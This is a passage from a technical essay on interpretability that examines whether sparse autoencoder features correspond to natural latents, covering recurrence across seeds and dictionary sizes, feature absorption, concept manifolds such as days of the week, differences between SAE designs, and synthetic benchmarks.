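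Simple agreement rates have the same flaw. If percent signs are as rare in the second half as in the first, and occur independently in each, a percent-sign feature has the same value in both halves 98% of the time, compared with 90.5% for a topic feature.

Mediation is also difficult for a single feature, because a variable cannot account for more dependence than its own entropy. A feature with 0.081 bits of entropy therefore cannot explain all of the 0.547 bits that the halves share, and the halves of real passages share far more than that. If the two halves are also always in the same language, English or French with equal probability whatever the topic, they share 1.547 bits. The topic alone leaves 1 bit unexplained and the language alone leaves 0.547, so only the two together mediate.

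So nearly every dictionary feature will fail the mediation test when researchers examine it alone, even if it represents a good concept. A fairer test holds the other shared variables fixed. For example, the topic again mediates exactly once the language is fixed. But this test requires a list of the other shared variables, and it then evaluates a whole set of features instead of a single one.

### What recurrence is evidence for

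Features could also recur for reasons other than natural latents. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, derive recurrence from the linear representation hypothesis alone. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list of M directions, called atoms. They also assume that the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations, and that their directions are distinct enough for an activation to determine which atoms are present.

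Under these assumptions they prove that no other dictionary that reconstructs the activations exactly can use fewer than K features per activation, and that a dictionary shorter than the original must use at least 2K for some activations. The result allows longer dictionaries that are no sparser.

Their second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom. With the right sparsity setting, such a dictionary still approximately recovers the most common atoms, those whose frequency exceeds, by a constant factor, the combined frequency of the atoms that don't fit. This theorem requires that, for any two atoms, each sometimes occurs without the other.

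Peng and colleagues illustrate the pressure toward atoms with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. With a tiny vocabulary, this person might coin the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word for the absence of a sidewalk. They would then have as many words as someone who says "tree" and "sidewalk", but their descriptions would be longer.

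The theory predicts that dictionaries of different sizes, or trained on different data, will share features. In its proponents' own tests on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 features reappeared in every larger dictionary.

The proofs don't refer to separate parts of a text or to the world outside the network, so they apply equally to an atom for percent signs and an atom for the topic. Both theories predict that features recur, but they differ on which should recur most. For Peng and colleagues, recurrence depends on how common the atom is in the training data. If features recur because they are natural latents, then among equally common features, those readable from separate parts of a text should recur more often. Comparing how often equally common features recur could distinguish the two theories.

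A feature that recurs across SAEs is not necessarily natural, because whatever makes one SAE learn a misleading feature can make the next one learn it too. For example, an L1 penalty that favours the combined cat+car direction does so for every seed.

A larger dictionary can sometimes reveal that a feature mixes unrelated concepts, even when retraining with a new seed would reproduce that feature. Peng and colleagues describe a feature in a 4,096-feature dictionary that fires on mathematical transforms, questions about the Transformers franchise and electrical transformers. Their dictionary of 131,072 features has separate features for these. They explain the mixed feature as a "molecule", a set of atoms that a small dictionary merges to save space.

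Retraining an SAE with a new seed or a larger dictionary will not show which features come from the text rather than from what the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, the usual quality measures and automatic explanations did not distinguish these SAEs from SAEs trained on the activations of trained models. A random network still preserves a great deal of information about its input. If features that come from the text recur across seeds or dictionary sizes, that is not evidence that the network has learned a concept.

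**Natural variables that fail to recur.** Recurrence of individual units is not necessary either, because two dictionaries can describe the same subspace with different axes. Suppose a network always represents three quantities, such as the speed, temperature and pressure of a machine, along three perpendicular directions. A second dictionary could use these axes instead, with each row giving one feature in terms of the original three:

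(2/3, 2/3, −1/3)

(−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

(2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

These are also perpendicular and of length 1. With a suitable offset to keep the readings positive, a TopK autoencoder that allows three active features gets zero error with either set. But the cosine similarity between any feature in one dictionary and any feature in the other is 0.67 or −0.33. Peng and colleagues use 0.7 as their default threshold for a match, so by their standard no feature in one dictionary matches any feature in the other.

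With only two quantities, the same threshold is instead too lenient. A feature that mixes two perpendicular directions equally has a similarity of 0.707 with each of them, so it would count as a match for either.

Sparsity prevents this freedom when the quantities occur separately, because using it would require three active features instead of one for an input with only one of the quantities. Sparsity does little to prevent it when the quantities are always present together. A researcher who finds that individual features don't recur should therefore check whether the subspace they span recurs.

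### Doubts about the strong feature hypothesis

The extra assumption that each natural latent gets its own unit is related to the strong feature hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, all of a network's computation uses directions in activation space, each direction has one meaning that a person can understand, and a long enough list of these directions would describe the network completely.

One reason for doubt is that it is hard to say which concepts are simple. "Dog" seems simple, but so does "greyhound", and it is unclear whether a network should have a feature for each or treat one as a variation on the other. Sparse training does not settle this by choosing the simplest description. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes by adding one of three colour directions to one of three shape directions. Six features are enough, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine features,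 one for each combination, needs only one active at a time, so memorising the combinations is sparser if the dictionary is large enough. Peng and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply here because it requires every pair of concepts to occur together sometimes, and no shape in the example has two colours. The example suggests that enlarging a dictionary can take it further from the variables the network uses.

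Sparse features can also look convincing when they reflect the data rather than the network's computation. Suppose an image generator draws animals from fifty attributes, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its later layers only do geometry with these attributes. An SAE trained on those layers while the network draws many kinds of animals might well find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", because each animal is a rare, recurring combination of attributes. Giraffes are a good candidate for a natural latent in the world, and the features would probably recur across seeds, but they would still be a poor description of how the network draws.

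Other features could be real but have no meaning in terms of the text. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a network has an internal variable like this, a dictionary might find it reliably, but it would not be a natural latent over any pair of passages. Researchers who look only at the texts that activate it would probably call it uninterpretable.

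The most basic doubt is whether a system has to represent explicitly everything it can be said to know. A chess program may prefer one move because a search through many later positions favours it. The program represents its final choice, but it may have no component that represents the reason. Philosophers of mind call this tacit representation, and Daniel Dennett argued that it was important long before sparse autoencoders existed. A language model could likewise follow a rule of grammar through many small tendencies, with no direction that represents the rule.

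This objection doesn't affect the natural latent theorem, which establishes only that the mediator contains the relevant information, however hard it is to extract. It is a bigger problem for the predictions about dictionary features, because if a network handles a natural latent tacitly, every dictionary may lack a feature for it. The dictionaries' agreement about the features they do have would not reveal the omission.

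### Condensation and agreement over sets of concepts

The language and topic example suggested testing whole sets of variables, which the mathematician Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation does. *Condensation*, an introduction to the theory, explains it with an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions at once. The clerk has notebooks, each labelled with the questions it is relevant to, and must fetch every notebook labelled with at least one of the visitor's questions. The less text the clerk has to fetch in total, the better.

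Suppose two questions each have a two-bit answer, and the answers share one bit. If each answer has its own notebook, someone who asks both questions reads four bits. If the shared bit goes in a third notebook, labelled with both questions, they read three bits, and someone who asks only one question still reads two. Minimizing the bits read therefore favors separating shared information from private information and labelling each piece correctly. In the probabilistic version of the theory, the notebooks are latent variables and the questions are the variables they help to explain. Eisenstat proved that two sets of latent variables must approximately correspond if both come close enough to the ideal number of bits read.

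Condensation puts the topic in a notebook labelled with both halves of the text, and the percent sign in one labelled with the first half only. On this view, the description of a dictionary feature is incomplete until a researcher has said which parts of the text the feature is about. Two dictionaries could agree on many features that are not natural latents over the two halves.

The theory also doesn't predict one-to-one matches in every case. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat expects a one-to-one correspondence when the concepts in each set cover different enough groups of observations. Otherwise, a small group of variables in one set still approximately determines each variable in the other.

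His example is a random walk, a running total that goes up or down by one at each step according to a coin flip. One observer summarises the walk by recording its position at certain times, chosen by repeatedly dividing the whole period into shorter intervals. Another observer divides the period at different points, and the two records may have no times in common. But the walk can't move far in a few steps, so a handful of positions in one record narrows down any position in the other.

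Dictionaries may relate to each other in this way. Measuring how well a few features of one dictionary predict a feature of the other might be a better test than looking for the most similar single feature. Under this test, two dictionaries would agree if one had a feature for "dog" and the other had several breed features that together determine it. A researcher would have to limit the number of predictors, since a large enough set would predict almost anything.

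*Condensation* points out that some distributions have no near-ideal set of latent variables, that its theory leaves out how much computation is needed, and that the theory's rule for fetching notebooks is hard to justify except by the results it gives. Eisenstat says he still lacks natural examples of the strongest version. In the main worked example, each observation is the sum of rolls from a few different biased dice.

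*Condensation* suggests treating a network's activations as the variables to explain, which could yield more interpretable features. Two researchers who did this well for the same network would arrive at similar concepts, but those concepts would describe that network's activations. To claim that the researchers share concepts for the world, we would need them to reach the same agreement when explaining text or some other common set of observations.

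### Too many natural latents

A further objection, which would apply even if every dictionary feature passed the tests, is that the world contains far more natural latents than any agent could use. A mouse needs to know whether a cat is nearby more than it needs to know what all cats have in common. The genome of an obscure microbe may satisfy mediation and redundancy over its cells as well as anything does, but almost no human or AI system needs to know about it. On this view, the theory picks out a huge collection of variables without identifying the few that deserve attention.

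Robert Adragna makes a related point about combinations. The dogs in a collection all share whatever makes them dogs. The grey dogs with three legs also share their colour and number of legs, so they have a more specific latent of their own, as does any other subset whose members have something extra in common. Ten dogs have 1,013 subsets of two or more. No system can learn a separate variable for every such subset in the world, so something other than naturalness has to determine which ones it learns.

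Proponents of natural latents reply that latents differ in how much of the world they cover. What cats have in common is relevant wherever there are cats, while one cat's genome is relevant only to that cat's cells. Without more specific information, a latent that covers more space and time is more likely to matter to a given agent. Information about the agent can override this, for example if the agent lives with that particular cat.

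This is a reasonable starting point, but it gives a tendency rather than a rule for choosing. For a language model, the amount of training text that a variable helps predict is probably a better guide than the volume of space it covers, which brings the reply close to Peng and colleagues' ordering by frequency. Widely useful variables should then recur in most dictionaries, while dictionaries of limited size could disagree about the rest, even if all their features stand for natural latents.

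### The lack of direct tests

As of October 2026, no published work appears to have tested mediation and redundancy on sparse autoencoder features, or on a language model's activations more generally. Researchers have measured recurrence instead, which requires only a way to compare features.

The closest thing to a test is an informal experiment with condensation's cost measure. It used GPT-2 Small's activations on the first eight tokens of 50,000 simple children's stories. The experimenter took candidate concepts from an SAE, principal component analysis (which finds the directions of greatest variance) and random directions, turned each into a yes-or-no variable, and labelled it with the token positions it correlated with. The SAE features had the lowest cost and the random directions the highest, though the gaps were modest. On random passages of web text, none of the methods did noticeably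 better than storing each token separately.

Principal component analysis clearly outperformed the SAE on a different task, where the shared information was which of fifty words had appeared first. Each SAE feature represented a single word and covered about 2% of cases, while each principal component split the fifty words more evenly. The experiment did not test the claim that matters for natural abstraction, that two dictionaries that score well contain the same concepts.

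A full test of mediation would be difficult, partly because language models take text as input, not lists of feature values. Redundancy is much easier to check. For each feature, a researcher could run the network on the two halves of many texts separately, record whether the feature fires in each half, and calculate the mutual information between the two records as a share of the feature's entropy. In the two-halves example, this share is about 55% for the topic and zero for the percent sign.

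## Synthetic data with known features

Comparing two dictionaries shows whether they agree, but not whether either is right, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses. With synthetic data, researchers choose the true features themselves, as a set of directions, and decide how often, how strongly and in what combinations they occur. They add up the directions present in each example to make artificial activations and train an SAE on the activations alone. Then they check how many of the true features the dictionary contains.

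*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes two scores for comparing dictionary features with true features. The first pairs them one to one and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs. The second matches each dictionary feature with the true feature whose presence it tracks best and calculates an F1 score. F1 combines precision P (how often the concept is present when the feature fires) with recall R (how often the feature fires when the concept is present) as 2PR/(P + R). For example, a feature that fires on every case of a concept and every case of two other equally common concepts has a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.5. The two scores can disagree because a feature can point in the right direction but fail to fire on some cases of its concept.

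An SAE can reconstruct activations well while recovering almost none of the features that generated them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test with 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions, 20 of them present on average. Every SAE had the correct dictionary size and sparsity. Three popular designs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but found almost none of the true features. A TopK autoencoder found nearly all of them in one of the test's two settings.

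This test packs many features into only 100 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in magnitude. If 20 features are present at strength 1, the reading along an absent feature's direction is the sum of 20 such overlaps, typically about 0.45 in magnitude. About 1% of the absent features, or roughly 40, will therefore have readings above 1, the average for a present feature. Nobody knows whether the layers of real language models pack features this densely.

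Synthetic data can therefore show that a training method fails in a particular way when the features have particular properties. The failure rate in synthetic data depends on settings the researcher chose, so it can't establish how often the failure happens in real models. Using synthetic data also assumes that a list of true features exists, which is disputed.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) try to narrow this gap. They consider most synthetic tests too small and unrealistic to be meaningful, so they built a large one whose features overlap, correlate and form hierarchies. SAEs trained on it show several problems also seen in SAEs trained on language models, such as reconstructing well while learning poor features. This suggests that the benchmark's settings are reasonable, although quite different settings might produce the same problems. They also found a new failure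 in Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over. These SAEs improved their reconstructions by exploiting interference between overlapping features, without learning the true features.

### Feature absorption

The best-understood failure involves a general concept and a specific one that never occurs without it. Suppose perpendicular unit vectors a and b represent sport and tennis. A text about football has activation a, and a text about tennis has activation a + b.

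Suppose 5% of texts are about tennis and 20% are about other sports. A dictionary with two units could give each concept its own unit, or it could keep one unit along a and point the other along (a + b)/√2, which also has length 1.

| Text | Separate units | Combined unit for tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Other sport (20%) | sport unit fires at 1, penalty 1 | sport unit fires at 1, penalty 1 |
| Tennis (5%) | both units fire at 1, penalty 2 | combined unit fires at √2, penalty 1.41 |
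| Average L1 penalty over all texts | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, so the second has the lower loss for any positive λ. But its sport unit does not fire on tennis. This is feature absorption, in which a general feature stops firing on cases that a more specific feature has taken over.

The combined unit involves no tradeoff because tennis never appears without sport, whereas the mixed cat+car direction has a net benefit only if cats and cars appear together often enough.

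An SAE can also reach this solution gradually. Let the sport unit read the activation along a − δb, and let the tennis unit point along b + δa, rescaled to length 1. The reconstruction is exact for any δ between 0 and 1. The penalty on a tennis text is

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

which falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1. Gradient descent therefore has a downhill path from the clean dictionary to the absorbing one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, who named the problem, prove a version of this without the length constraint, in which the penalty falls from 2 to 1.

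They also trained SAEs on a toy dataset with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature was present 25% of the time and the other three were each present 5% of the time. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four units recovered all of them. They then made one of the rare features occur only alongside the common one and left everything else unchanged. The unit for the common feature stopped firing whenever that rare feature was present, and the rare feature's unit pointed along the sum of the two. The other two units were still correct.

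Absorption also occurs in less tidy data. In one variant, the rare feature occurred without the common one 5% of the time. The common feature's unit then fired at 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1.00 when its feature was alone. In another variant, the strength of the common feature varied. With the rare feature present, the common feature's unit fired at 0.22 when the true strength was 1 and not at all when it was 0.75. A researcher reading this unit would see a weak signal or none, even though the common feature was present.

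Removing the L1 penalty doesn't necessarily prevent absorption. Chanin and colleagues also saw it with a BatchTopK SAE, a TopK variant that averages its allowance of active units over a batch of inputs. Their data for this test had 12 features, and the SAE could use two units per input on average. By their stated probabilities, an average of 2.14 features were present, slightly more than the allowance. Absorption reduces the units needed to 1.9. A larger allowance would weaken the pressure toward absorption in a TopK autoencoder, whereas an L1 penalty favors absorption at any setting.

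Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about hierarchies. They prove a version of their recovery theorem for data in which a general feature is active whenever a specific one is, and they expect a large enough dictionary with a suitable sparsity setting to contain both. Their dictionaries have a fixed limit on the number of active features and no penalty for activity within that limit, so the theorem doesn't cover dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty.

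Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for that model. They tested a property whose correct value is obvious, the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and found the dictionary feature that aligned best with the probe. No SAE's features were as accurate as the probes.

In one dictionary of about 16,000 features, a feature for "starts with S" has an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can name its first letter. A different feature fires on variants of "short". Its cosine similarity with the probe is 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as the main feature normally would, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts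 with S" direction.

Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the model uses this. Setting the "short" feature to zero reduced the model's preference for S far more than removing any other feature did. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from the feature before setting it to zero.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. Their measure probably undercounts, since it ignores cases where several features share the absorption or where the main feature still fires weakly. It also covers only first letters. The rate for topics, emotions or intentions could be quite different, and measuring it would require labelled data for each.

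Absorption doesn't prevent the general concept from being a natural latent. Suppose either half of a text is enough to tell whether the text is about sport and whether it is about tennis. At the rates above, whether a text is about sport has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Knowing only whether the sport unit fires leaves 0.27 bits of uncertainty, a third of the total. Knowing whether each of the two units fires leaves none, because a text is about sport exactly when at least one of them fires.

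A redundancy check wouldn't catch the problem, because the sport unit now means "sport other than tennis", which is as easy to read from either half as sport itself. The theorem gives no reason to reject the unit either, since the two units together carry the same information as the two concepts.

### Concepts that form curves

Absorption can damage a dictionary even when every concept has its own direction. Concepts without a single direction, such as the days of the week, which form a two-dimensional cycle, cause different problems. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) treat such a concept as a manifold, a low-dimensional and possibly curved shape in activation space. They model an activation as a sum of points, one from the manifold of each concept present. A concept with a single direction is the special case where the manifold is a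 straight line.

They found many such shapes in Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta language model. Its activations for days form a circle, those for years a helix, and those for colours a bowl-shaped surface. When they moved an activation step by step between neighbouring values, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the shapes affect what the model does.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of this work by the interpretability company behind it, describes three ways for a dictionary to represent such a shape. Seven days spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 illustrate them:

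- Shattering: each feature covers one spot. The dictionary has seven features, one per day, and exactly one fires at strength 1.
- Compact capture: a few features work together as a coordinate system for the whole circle. Strengths can't be negative, so without help from the SAE's offset this takes at least three features. With four, pointing up, down, left and right, every day is a mix of at most two.
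- Dilution: a moderate number of features cover overlapping stretches of the circle, and several fire for each day.

Four features can describe the circle of days, but their L1 penalty averages about 1.27 per day, compared with 1 when each of the seven days has its own feature. A sparsity penalty therefore favours shattering the circle into seven features if the dictionary has room for them.

The four-feature version is also not unique, because other axes work too, as they did for the machine's speed, temperature and pressure. Turning all four directions by the same angle still reconstructs every day exactly and changes the average penalty by less than 1%. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that dictionaries differ between runs partly because "multiple equivalent bases or tilings can represent the same underlying geometry".

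How much two shattered dictionaries can differ depends on the concept. Days of the week are discrete, so both dictionaries should have a feature for Monday. Temperature is continuous, so one dictionary might divide it at 10 degrees and another at 14. Both would be accurate, but the boundaries would be arbitrary.

To see which of the three occurs, Bhalla and colleagues made synthetic data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each activation was the sum of points from four shapes in 128 dimensions. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 features, of which between 3 and 25 were active at a time. The shapes shattered when very few features were active, compact capture was best at an intermediate number, and dilution occurred when many were active. Goodfire describes dilution as conceptually between shattering and compact capture, but in this experiment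 it came from allowing more active features than compact capture needs.

The team then trained five SAE designs on Llama's activations, at several sizes and sparsity settings. Adding more features kept improving the reconstruction of a shape well past the number of dimensions the shape occupies, a sign of dilution. To represent calendar years, most SAEs learned some features for the last digit, which fire on one year in each decade, and others for the decade. The synthetic result shows that an SAE can capture a shape compactly, but researchers set sparsity for a whole layer at once, and a setting that suits a circle may not suit a larger shape.

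When an SAE splits one structure into several features, it can be hard to recognise that they belong together. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* shows a curve in a language model that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". An SAE represents this curve with 23 features. Their automatic labels refer to things such as words beginning with "Hor", statistical correlation, human evolution and party names in legal opinions, and none mentions rhyme.

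Bhalla and colleagues therefore group features by which ones tend to fire together or exclude one another. On the synthetic data, their groups matched the true shapes. On Llama, the method recovered the shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping features by the cosine similarity of their directions failed, because features that cover different parts of one curve can point in quite different directions. The team warns that its method is also unreliable when features respond to a mixture of things.

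Bhalla and colleagues also compared the different SAEs with one another. The features matched poorly, but on the activations belonging to a particular shape, the SAEs' codes arranged the points in very similar ways. This agreement supports the claim that the shape is a property of the network. It doesn't show that the SAEs independently found the concept because, as they point out, any SAE that reconstructs activations accurately has to preserve their arrangement.

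A concept stored as a curve can still be a natural latent. For example, the weekday may be a natural latent for two news reports written on the same day. The weekday has an entropy of 2.81 bits if all seven are equally likely. A feature for Tuesday alone carries 0.59 bits, about a fifth, so it leaves most of what the reports share unexplained. All seven features together carry all 2.81 bits, as do the four features of the compact version. In both cases the natural latent corresponds to a group of features, so a search for the single best-matching feature would find only part of it.

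### What each SAE design assumes

Autoencoder designs differ in which concepts they can isolate. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives these differences from the set of activations on which a unit can fire. In a ReLU autoencoder, a unit fires when a weighted sum of the activation's entries passes a threshold, so it fires on every activation on one side of a flat boundary. The same holds for JumpReLU, which sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Both designs can therefore isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from the others.

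This fails if two concepts differ only in strength. Suppose one concept has activations around 1 along some direction and another has activations around 3 along the same direction. A unit that points that way and fires at 1 also fires at 3, so it can't isolate the weaker concept.

A TopK unit fires only if it is among the k strongest, so the region where it fires depends on the other units and has a more flexible shape. Hindupur and colleagues show that this design suits concepts that differ in angle. But TopK uses the same number of units for every input, which amounts to assuming that all concepts have the same number of dimensions.

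They tested these predictions with clusters of points standing in for concepts. In two dimensions, the ReLU and JumpReLU designs reached an F1 of 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but never exceeded 0.5 on a cluster closer to the origin that a flat boundary couldn't separate. TopK scored moderately on both. In a second test, five clusters occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK's error on a cluster fell below 20% of the variance only when k exceeded that cluster's dimension, while the other designs' error stayed below 20% for nearly all clusters and settings.

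Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE, SpaDE, to handle both properties. It stores a set of example points and describes each activation as a weighted average of the nearest ones. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both clusters in the first test. It also had the most specific units on activations from DINOv2, an image model, and some of those units perfectly matched a single object class, such as French horns.

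The team acknowledges that these tests favour SpaDE in one respect, because each activation contained only one concept. Bhalla and colleagues prove that a design of this kind can't separate concepts that add together. If activations combine a day and a month, each stored point stands for a particular pair, such as Tuesday in March. Covering every pair takes 84 points, whereas 19 ordinary features would be enough, one for each of the seven days and twelve months. On Llama's activations, SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance, well below the 85% the team required of the SAEs in its main analysis.

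No dictionary design tested so far suits every kind of concept, and the natural latent conditions give no reason to prefer one design. A concept that a network encodes by strength can satisfy mediation and redundancy just as a concept with its own direction can, so a ReLU dictionary's failure to isolate a concept is not evidence that the concept isn't a natural latent. Since two ReLU dictionaries miss the same kinds of concept, agreement between dictionaries of different designs would be stronger evidence for a natural latent than agreement between two of the same design.

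## Retraining the dictionary with a different random seed

No list of true features exists for a real language model, so the simplest check on a dictionary is to train it again and see whether it learns the same features. The researcher changes only the random seed, which sets the dictionary's starting weights, and keeps the network, layer, dictionary size and training settings fixed.

Dictionaries trained with different seeds will probably differ somewhat, because the training loss has many local optima (dictionaries that no small change improves) and the starting weights influence which one a run reaches. The important question is how much they differ and in what way.

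### Deciding when two features match

Shuffling the units of a sparse autoencoder changes the positions of its features but not the function it computes. Researchers therefore compute the cosine similarity between every feature in one dictionary and every feature in the other, and use these similarities to pair the features.

The best-match rule pairs each feature in the first dictionary with the most similar feature in the second, so several features can share a partner. One-to-one matching gives each feature its own partner and looks for the pairing with the highest total similarity, which a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm can find efficiently. A made-up example with two features in each dictionary shows how the rules can disagree:

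| | Feature B1 | Feature B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A1 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Feature A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Best match pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and both pairs are close. One-to-one matching can pair A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, for a total similarity of 1.25, or A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.30. The method uses the pairing with the higher total, so A1 is matched to B2 at a similarity of 0.40 even though it is nearly identical to B1.

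On real dictionaries the two rules almost always agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found essentially the same share of matching features under both. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that about 98% of the features that passed either rule passed both.

Most studies count two features as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, meaning the angle between them is at most about 46 degrees. Paulo and Belrose found that the similarities of matched pairs form two groups, one high and one low, so the exact threshold matters less than it would if the similarities were spread evenly. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, fewer features recurred for every SAE design they tried, but the ranking of the designs stayed the same.

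Researchers can compare two features by their encoder vectors, their decoder vectors, or both. Paulo and Belrose match encoder and decoder vectors separately, and they call a feature shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder vectors. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a lenient decoder-only count, a strict encoder-and-decoder count, and the average best-match similarity.

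Average similarity doesn't show how many features two dictionaries share. If half of a dictionary's features have an exact counterpart in the other and the rest reach a similarity of only 0.6, the average is 0.8. It is also 0.8 if every feature reaches 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, 50% of the features count as shared in the first case and 100% in the second.

Features with similar directions could still behave differently. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) therefore also matched features by how strongly they fired on 50,000 images, using several kinds of dictionary trained on CLIP, a model of images and text. The dictionaries ranked in the same order of consistency as when features were matched by decoder vectors. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) also tests whether removing either of two matched features has the same effect on the network's output. In the image model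 DINOv2, a larger share of matched pairs passed in layer 11 than in layer 6, so matching directions were a poorer guide to a feature's effect in the earlier layer.

### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the output of a feedforward block in Pythia-160M, a small open language model. A feedforward block is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two autoencoders shared only 42% of their features.

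They then trained seven more dictionaries, for a total of nine, and about 35% of features appeared in only one run. If every feature had the same 42% chance of turning up in any other run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%, would be missing from all eight others. So features must differ greatly in how reliably they recur. Roughly a third almost never do, and the rest must recur about 65% of the time on average to produce the 42%. The share found in only one run kept falling slowly as the number of runs grew, but the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

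For Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tested, two dictionaries with 131,000 features had only 30% in common. Experiments with other settings showed what affects the overlap:

- A larger dictionary reduces it.
- A larger k also reduces it.
- Longer training increases it.
- SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlap more than TopK autoencoders, even at the same sparsity.

Seeds agree best when k is small, but feature absorption is also more common then, which suggests that absorption is not the main cause of the disagreement between seeds. The effect of the L1 penalty helps explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, found that more than 90% of features recurred.

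*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) used the best-match rule and found that ordinary ReLU+L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 Small were similar across seeds. SAEs trained only to preserve the network's final predictions, without having to rebuild the activations, learned quite different features with each seed. The features were similar across seeds again when the team added a penalty for changing the activations in later layers. Many sets of features can therefore lead to the same predictions, which is a small-scale version of Alice's problem with Bob.

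Paulo and Belrose also checked whether unshared features were meaningful. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to guess which of 200 passages activated the feature. Half of them did. Explanations of features that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but many features that appeared in only one run also scored well. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87. The feature matched to it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and apparently fired on fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its contrast, so it shows only that such cases exist.

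A feature for percent signs, by contrast, had a counterpart with a similarity of 0.75, and both explanations scored at least 0.95. So the country names failed the seed test and the percent sign passed, even though the percent sign was the earlier example of a variable that is not a natural latent.

### Whether dictionaries should agree

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space but not a complete list of the features a model uses. By contrast, *Position* mainly recommends that researchers treat consistency across runs as essential and report it routinely. If each run gives new features, researchers have to interpret them all again, and nobody can easily verify a claim that a particular feature causes a behaviour.

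The argument that dictionaries can be consistent across seeds starts from a theorem about dictionary learning. Suppose no two different codes with at most k active features produce the same activation. Then, given a suitable set of examples, any two dictionaries that reconstruct all of them exactly, using k features per example, are identical apart from the order and scale of their features. TopK autoencoders roughly fit this description because k is fixed and training reduces the reconstruction error.

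The theorem's conditions are far from those of a real SAE. With m features in the dictionary, the set of examples has size

k × C(m, k)²

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of m. For a dictionary of 16,384 features with 64 active, this is about 10³⁶³. The number is sufficient, though, and may not be necessary. In a synthetic test with 16 true features in 8 dimensions and 3 active at a time, the formula gives 940,800, but TopK autoencoders trained on 50,000 examples recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.97. Ordinary ReLU+L1 autoencoders reached 0.63.

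That test used a dictionary with exactly as many units as true features. With 160 units for 80 true features, TopK dictionaries still had a similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but only 0.77 between seeds. *Position* attributes this to spare capacity, since several units can match the same true feature well and each run ends up with a different selection. With 80 units for 800 true features, similarity was 0.75 to the true features and 0.60 between seeds. Two dictionaries can therefore disagree substantially even when each is nearly right, and the gap between the two similarities is widest when the dictionaries are too large. Nobody knows which case applies to a real language model, but a dictionary may well be too large for common kinds of concept and too small for rare ones.

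On Pythia-160M, TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features had an average similarity of 0.80 between seeds. This figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers tried several training settings for each SAE design and kept the one with the highest consistency. They also asked a language model to rate how similar the explanations of matched features were. The average rating was 8.3 out of 10 for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58, and 4.1 for pairs between 0.34 and 0.58.

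### Which features are stable

Two or three runs can show how many features recur but give only a crude idea of how reliably each one does. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2's activations at layer 7, with 16,384 features and k = 64. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a match. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. Most features reappeared in either nearly all of the other dictionaries or almost none, and the first group was much larger.

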